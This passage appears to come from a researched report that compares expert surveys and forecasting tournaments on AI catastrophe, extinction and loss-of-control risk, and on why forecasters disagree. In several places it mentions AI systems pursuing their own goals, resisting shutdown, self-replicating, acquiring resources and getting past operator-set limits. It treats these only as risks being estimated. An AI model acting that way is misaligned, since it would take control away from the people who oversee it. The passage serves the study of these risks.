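The Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from 19 May to 10 June 2026, surveying experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and once assuming rapid progress, which produces AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

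If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent. The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose protective rules.

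The panel thinks a smaller disaster is likely. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent, while the public's figure was 35 percent. If such an event happens, experts give a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62 percent gives an overall chance of about 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031. These figures are approximate because medians don't multiply exactly.

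Most of these events probably wouldn't count as loss of control. Forecasters most often expected them to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Such an event might serve as a warning, but faulty software in a power grid may not lead anyone to prepare for a system that resists being switched off.

The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance of one by 2100, compared with 10 percent for an AI-related one. The institute then calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert. The median share was about two thirds under rapid progress and about 30 percent under slow progress. So these experts think AI will be the main source of catastrophic risk only if it advances quickly.

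None of these numbers is a probability of losing control. That probability could be higher or lower, because loss of control and mass death can each happen without the other.

### Systems that pursue their own goals

The best published estimate for something like active loss of control comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study that the University of Queensland announced in June. In it, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees anonymous summaries of everyone's answers between rounds. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025, with optional reasons. In October and again in November, they saw the panel's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three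 rounds.

Repeating the questions clears up disagreements that come from misreading a definition, which helps with a list of 24 overlapping risks. It may also draw people towards the average simply because it is the average. Saeri and colleagues report that experts still differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, and that misalignment was among the risks with more disagreement.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A million deaths, a $100 billion loss or a worldwide collapse of democracy or privacy would each reach the top level. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The research team deliberately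 left those efforts vague, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another an international treaty.

One of the 24 risks is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The average estimated probability of catastrophic harm from this by late 2030 was 9 percent with pragmatic mitigations, 8 points lower than the figure of about 17 percent under business as usual. For the category closest to passive loss of control, in which people delegate key decisions to AI, the probability was between 5 and 10 percent with mitigations.

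Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a 17 percent chance of catastrophe within five years from just one of 24 risks, which is surprisingly high. The low financial threshold explains some of it, since a $100 billion loss was enough to count as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same sum for its smaller event, and its experts gave roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031 to all AI-driven events of that size combined, including any that killed as few as 50 people. Saeri's panel gave about the same probability to a single kind of AI failure, even though its death threshold was a million. Its definition also included harms to democracy and privacy, which might explain some of the difference.

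The 17 percent is also a mean, and the median may be much lower, as it was in the AI Impacts survey. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, which for misalignment meant 125 people. People who specialise in misalignment have usually already decided that it is a serious problem. The study acknowledges this, and adds that AI risk specialists may be less well calibrated than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

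Adding up the study's 24 probabilities would be a mistake because the risks are closely related. A single event could involve a dangerous capability, a misaligned system and a cyberattack. Under business as usual, 18 of the risks have at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85 percent, but the research team didn't ask for a combined probability and warns against inferring a high one.

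The experts expected pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations to reduce the probability of catastrophe from misalignment by almost half. The remaining risk is still high by the standards of other industries. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by MIT, which ran the study with Queensland, notes that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

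### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and nine people said 70 percent or more.

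This question didn't mention AI. Most people at such a meeting presumably had AI in mind, but at least one put most of the probability on other routes, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also understood disempowerment in different ways. Some wouldn't count a future in which AI systems are in charge but human values still shape what happens. One put extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility that need not be bad.

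The 25 percent may also include futures in which a small group of humans uses obedient AI to seize power permanently. In the same survey, 73 percent of respondents wanted the field to put more resources into that danger, while respondents on average leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about where extra money would help most, so the answers don't show which danger respondents think is more likely. But they make it hard to read the 25 percent as the chance that AI systems escape human control.

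These respondents expect AGI at about the same time as the security practitioners do. Their survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033. Respondents who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so the dates account for only about 6 percent of the variation in those estimates.

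Like other safety researchers, these respondents are a self-selected group, and their lowest answer was 5 percent. The result is poor evidence of what AI experts in general believe, but perhaps better evidence of what people often called doomers believe. Even in this group, the typical member thinks humanity will probably avoid both extinction and permanent disempowerment this century.

### Personal estimates from inside the companies

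Some higher numbers came from current and former employees of the leading AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly accused both companies of risking human extinction in a race to build self-improving AI. Colleagues and researchers at other companies then gave their own estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three of them. Klainerman, a mathematician, considers fears of extinction widely exaggerated, so he had no obvious reason to inflate the estimates.

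Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent, but the statement Klainerman cites gives no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, also without giving a period.

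None of these numbers came from a systematic survey. Nobody asked the four researchers the same question, agreed on a forecast date with them, or surveyed their colleagues. Nanda's estimate comes from video testimonials that the safety nonprofit Palisade Research collected from people who wanted to share their worries with the public. A researcher who thought the risk was 0.1 percent would have had little reason to take part, and a newspaper would have had little reason to report that estimate.

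The missing details can greatly change what an estimate means. Hubinger's 10 percent covers a decade, whereas Nanda's might cover a century. Williams' condition matters even more. If he thought regulation or a slowdown was 80 percent likely, and that either would remove the danger, his overall estimate for the three years would be 14 percent. If he thought neither would happen, it would be 70 percent. We can't tell from the reported statement which is closer.

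These estimates are still useful evidence, because insiders may know about systems and plans that outsiders don't. They show that some well-placed researchers think extinction is a serious possibility within years or decades, but not how common that view is. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, suggests that a weaker version of the worry is widespread. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 2 percent could have agreed with it.

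### Comparing the results

The table gives the main results of the four surveys. It leaves out the insiders' estimates, since those don't describe any group.

| Event | Horizon | Condition | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Ten years | None | 111 US security practitioners | Median 33% |
| AI-caused catastrophe kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | None | The same practitioners | 26% of them say 10% or more |
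| AI-driven human extinction | 50 years | None | The same practitioners | Majority say below 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Slow AI progress | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts | Medians 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
| AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Rapid AI progress | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts | Medians 1%, 5% and 10% |
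| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | None | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts | Median 62% |
| Catastrophic harm from AI pursuing its own goals | Late 2030 | No new mitigations | 125 Delphi panelists | Mean about 17% |
| Catastrophic harm from AI pursuing its own goals | Late 2030 | Pragmatic mitigations | 125 Delphi panelists | Mean 9% |
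| Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | None | 59 leaders in existential risk | Median 25% |

The practitioners' 33 percent and the safety leaders' 25 percent look similar until one notices that the first covers ten years and the second about 74. A simple way to compare them is to work out the constant yearly risk that would add up to each. If the probability over *n* years is *P*, the yearly rate is

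1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

If the annual risk is constant, the 33 percent over 10 years estimated by the practitioners (US security officials) is 1 − 0.67^(1/10), or about 3.9 percent a year. The safety leaders' 25 percent over 74 years is 1 − 0.75^(1/74), or about 0.4 percent a year. Taken at face value, the practitioners' estimate of annual risk would be about ten times the safety leaders'.

The two groups' forecasts can't be compared directly, mainly because they cover different events. The practitioners could count a case in which an AI system operated outside human control for a month, did a lot of damage and was then brought back under control. The safety leaders' question counted only permanent outcomes. If one loss of control in nine were permanent, the practitioners' 33 percent would imply a 3.7 percent chance of permanent loss within ten years, close to the 3.8 percent that the safety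 leaders' yearly rate gives over the same period. Nobody asked the practitioners how many losses of control would be permanent, but one in nine seems compatible with their low figures for mass death and extinction.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. At 3.9 percent a year, the chance of losing control by 2100 would be about 95 percent, which is a much stronger claim than the practitioners made. The safety leaders probably don't think the danger is spread evenly over the century either, since most of them expect AGI by 2035. If they put all of their 25 percent in the fifteen years after 2030, the rate during those years would be about 1.9 percent a year, almost five times the average.

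The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave figures for three dates, which allow a rough estimate of how the risk changes over time. Under rapid progress, its medians imply a risk of catastrophe of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. These experts seem to think the danger will decline, but not disappear, if humanity gets through the first few decades of very capable AI.

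Mass death gives a fairer comparison between groups, because two of the surveys asked about it over nearly the same period. Most practitioners gave less than 10 percent, and typically 1 to 5 percent, for a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. The panel's experts gave 1 to 5 percent, depending on the pace of progress, for one that kills more than 800 million, and would presumably have given a higher probability for the lower death toll. So the practitioners may be less worried about mass death than the experts, even though the practitioners' 33 percent in the table is much higher than the experts' numbers.

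The similarities between the surveys shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation, since some people worked on more than one. Tkeshelashvili, who led the practitioners' survey, also co-wrote the Delphi study. Many of the Delphi study's authors sat on its panel. Two of the four people who wrote the practitioners' survey work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel.

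## Why experts disagree and how their past forecasts fared

Differences in wording and time horizon explain many of the gaps between surveys, but large gaps remain when everyone answers the same question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 well-informed people for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median answer in the more worried half was 250 times the median in the other half. Disagreement like this comes partly from who gets asked and may also come from differences in what people know. Experts also disagree about how AI will develop and reason differently about events that have never happened.

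### Who gets asked

The safety leaders who gave a median of 25 percent in February 2026 were attending a summit on existential risk, so a high number was unsurprising. Critics of the survey said the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, recommended memos by its prominent members, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. One critic guessed that the invited circle represents about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk but thought the memos had mattered less, because attendees' votes soon decided which ones got attention and many people had probably answered the poll before reading them.

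Who gets surveyed affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive as well as estimates of its risk. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career on its dangers, so a survey of safety leaders will tend to miss people with long timelines. Selection can also lower risk estimates in surveys of people who build AI, because those who think it is dangerous may avoid such jobs.

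The audience at a Harvard University event in March 2026 was an extreme case. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the 89 who answered the survey both before and after the event. Before it, their median estimate of existential risk from AI was near 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who were asked a slightly different question.

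The organisers also asked, in the same words as two earlier polls, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed, compared with 70 percent of US voters in 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion on campus may have shifted since then, but probably not by 50 points, so the audience was probably more concerned about AI than the student body as a whole.

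### What experts know

Some people who work on AI safety suspect that their colleagues would worry more if they knew the arguments. The best evidence for this comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, got 111 responses, and asked how well respondents knew terms from machine learning and AI safety. Of the respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

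The people who knew least about these safety concepts were the least concerned. Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 for "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry staff. Still, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

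Field recommends explaining the basic concepts better, which would help if ignorance causes the lack of concern. But concern could easily be what leads people to learn the concepts, because those who already worry about AI read about its dangers. The sample had only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The vocabulary test may also measure membership of a community more than understanding. A person can judge whether an operator could switch off a server without knowing the phrase "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what humanity would want if it were wiser). Safety researchers also knew slightly less than the others about machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same data to argue that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

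The Harvard event is a better test in one respect, because it followed the same people over time. They heard a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the moderator raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of audience questions. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

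So an hour of argument can make newcomers more worried. But Soares was arguing for one side and co-wrote the study, and nobody ran a matching event with a sceptical speaker, who might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction. Before the talk, people who knew little about the subject were about as worried as people who knew a lot, which suggests that knowledge is not the main cause of concern.

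### The persuasion tournament of 2022

If experts disagree because they lack knowledge, exchanging arguments should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 169 people. Just over half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

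The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally after reading another team's arguments. For questions about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting others' forecasts. It also gave prizes for good written explanations, so participants had a reason to persuade each other.

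Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
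| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

After months of discussion, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it was 200 times the superforecasters', although both groups thought extinction that soon was very unlikely.

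Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when their forecasts can't be checked for decades. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That fits both their explanation and an honest belief that dangerous AI will arrive in the 2040s. Their stronger evidence is that the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run, as one might expect of people who mostly talk to others who share their concern.

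Participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, gave lower risks. Among the five AI experts who scored in the top fifth, the median risk of catastrophe by 2100 was 3 percent, compared with 12 percent for AI experts overall, but five people is a small sample. The superforecasters' overall advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so this advantage is weak evidence that they are better at predicting future events.

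Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose from about 0.2 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent, so the two medians still differed by a factor of six under the same assumption. The comparison with the earlier estimates is rough because the new question didn't say that AI had to be the cause.

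The two groups agreed much more about priorities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks to humanity. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the survey after the tournament, and only when they imagined allocating $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

### Eight weeks with the other side

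Some readers thought the tournament hadn't given the case for AI risk a fair chance. Many participants were new to it and had dozens of other questions to answer. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI.

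The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned group were safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The sceptics read essays making the case for concern and asked AI risk specialists questions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

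Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

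Each side could describe the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have divided them. But these sceptics had already taken part in one tournament without changing their minds, and a typical machine-learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence may be easier to persuade. Ignorance could therefore explain some of the differences in Field's survey but hardly any of the disagreement between well-informed people.

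This kind of stubbornness also appears in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, when asked whether anyone's beliefs had changed, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in these collaborations described some updating, 24 percent described none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

### What each side expects to happen

Despite their different headline forecasts, sceptics and concerned participants agreed on some long-run questions. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 percent, and the concerned 88 percent, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The groups were also fairly close on whether AI would cause human extinction, halve the human population or make human life miserable within a thousand years, with the sceptics at 30 percent and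 the concerned at 40 percent.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for a year, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Displacement resembles the passive form of loss of control, though it isn't quite the same, and some participants might have welcomed it. The typical sceptic seems to expect something like it eventually, with centuries to prepare. Several sceptics objected to that label, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

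Much of the remaining disagreement is about what goals AI systems will have. The sceptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, that few of these require getting rid of humans, and that systems trained on human data will probably pick up human values. The concerned participants replied that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. They added that somebody will eventually build a system with an open-ended goal, even if most developers are careful.

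The sceptics also doubted that an AI could kill people in the most remote places, but this explains little of the gap. When asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the concerned group gave a median probability of 32 percent and the sceptics gave 1 percent.

Field found a similar split among the 111 survey respondents. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that operators could always turn a system off. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Because people tend to hold these beliefs together, a single disagreement about the nature of AI can look like several separate ones in a survey.

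Experts also disagree about whether AI will soon speed up its own development. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews about this question, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Most described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that develop AI on their own, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies.

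Company researchers may be right because they see unreleased models and know how much of their own work those models already do. Or they may have joined these companies because they already believed AI would transform the world, and then spent years among colleagues who agreed. The interviews don't show which explanation matters more. They also don't show how common either view is, since only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted, and the team looked for many of those invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI.

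Someone can doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion and still worry about losing human control. One professor expected that once people became the bottleneck in research, companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". That could lead to passive loss of control at almost any speed, though a faster process would leave less time to notice and reverse it.

### Reasoning without past cases

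There is no base rate for loss of control (a measure of how often similar things have happened before), so forecasters have to choose a substitute. The sceptics in the collaboration started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. For example, large mammals died out on most continents after humans reached them. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to very different forecasts.

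Sceptics also tended to multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for catastrophe, while the other group multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30 percent chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, which leaves about a 67 percent chance of catastrophe. Either list might seem quite plausible on its own. One participant called the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure", and several sceptics named the long chain of steps to catastrophe as their main disagreement with the other group.

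Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued about whether the group concerned about AI risk relies too much on theory. One suggested that it has to, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to convince forecasters with good track records is a bad sign.

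The reply is a good reason to doubt a forecast of 50 percent, but it doesn't justify the sceptics' median of 0.12 percent. If only one such argument in twenty is right, and this one would imply a 50 percent risk if it were right, it still contributes a risk of 2.5 percent. To reach 0.12 percent, one would have to think that fewer than one in 400 such arguments is right.

Each side also trusts its own people. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much participants could expect the answer to each of several dozen questions to change their forecasts. The most informative question for the median sceptic was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, one of the most informative was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, but this wouldn't have changed the median sceptic's forecast.

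Participants found a few near-term events that mattered to both sides. One of the most useful was whether METR, which tests AI for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and the median concerned participant 25 percent. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1 percent. If it didn't, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to about 23 percent. Learning the answer would be expected to close about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

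Even these conditional forecasts varied with how long people spent on them. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how the risk would change if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Such events made concerned participants much more worried when they spent ten minutes on the question, but made the median participant less worried when they spent an hour, perhaps because disasters on that scale might provoke a response. Their individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

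### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and their median date was 2035. Experts had given it an 8.6 percent chance, and their median date was 2030.

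Language models also exceeded most participants' expectations, though less dramatically, on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across those tests and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for the experts.

On the climate questions, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists just tend to expect faster progress in the technologies they follow, which would explain why they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate.

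Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The typical participant did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but it still didn't beat the trend formula.

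Forecasters who looked only a year ahead did better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most respondents had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

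| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software issues | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
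| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from the one for cybersecurity. The forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse; some were too high and others too low. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error on revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than the others did, and were about equally accurate.

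The survey question closest to loss of control was whether OpenAI would raise its "model autonomy" rating from low to medium. This rating covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown. The median forecaster gave the rise a 65 percent chance, and it happened. Forecasters gave only a 30 percent chance to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that happened too. OpenAI rates its own models, so forecasters were partly predicting the company's judgement.

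The most recent detailed forecasts come from the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

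These dates assume that the event happens before 2100, so they are earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. If there is a 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen before then, the overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, probably in the late 2050s. The security practitioners and the summit attendees had said 2032 and 2033. Their definitions differed, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

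The panel's short-term forecasts may prove too low, because most of the growth it expected by the end of 2026 has already happened. When the survey opened, AI had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this task length would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

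The median expert forecast that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. By December 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their success rate may still be below 80 percent, but the experts' 2030 forecast now looks late.

In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but by 2026 they expected slightly faster progress. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 rose about twice as much as experts' estimates did. The later forecasters may not be the same people who took part in the tournament, but events seem to have changed superforecasters' minds about AI progress more than months of argument had changed their minds about AI risk.

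### How much trust a good record earns

The tournament gives some reason to trust the experts' forecasts about losing control of AI, because they forecast its capabilities better than superforecasters did. On each of the four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four results. If those results count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is only between 2 and 4 to 1.

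Even if the experts understood the pace of progress better, the superforecasters' own answers suggest a limit to how much that should change their estimate of the risk. When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1 percent, still below the experts' 2 percent without that assumption. A better view of capabilities might therefore justify multiplying a sceptic's estimate by four or five, but it can't justify the factor of 200 that separates the sceptics in the collaboration from the concerned group.

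Active loss of control depends on a system's propensities and deployment as well as its capabilities. Passive loss of control depends mostly on what companies and governments choose to hand over to AI systems. Forecasting those choices is more like forecasting revenue or public concern, where the 2025 forecasters did worst, than forecasting a benchmark score.

The institute also checked whether the tournament's more accurate participants held different views about long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. This evidence is limited, because the 38 questions may not have separated good forecasters of AI from bad ones. Most had nothing to do with AI, and many asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, nobody can currently cite a good short-term record as a reason to believe either the high or the low estimates.

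Waiting won't do much to settle the disagreement either. A worried forecaster might give loss of control a 4 percent chance by 2030, while a sceptic gives it almost none. The worried forecaster is then giving a safe outcome a 96 percent chance and the sceptic nearly 100 percent, so if 2030 passes safely, the result favours the sceptic by a ratio of only about 1.04 to 1. A loss of control would settle the disagreement, but far too late to be useful.

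Smaller, more frequent events would make a better test. Forecasters could predict how many times a year AI systems will get past the limits their operators set, how long operators will take to notice, and how often the first attempt to shut a system down will fail. Those questions would produce enough answers to give forecasters a track record within a few years. Forecasters who did well would still have to guess how a contained failure becomes an uncontained one, but that requires much less extrapolation than starting from a mathematics competition.

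## Why an uncertain arrival date complicates preparation

Experts probably won't agree on a date in time for anyone to plan around it, so people who want to prepare have to start without knowing how long they have. Protective measures are slow to put in place. If a government needs five years to pass a law, train inspectors and set up an agency, it has to begin five years before the danger arrives, but forecasts of that date range from next year to the next century.

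### How widely the forecasts spread

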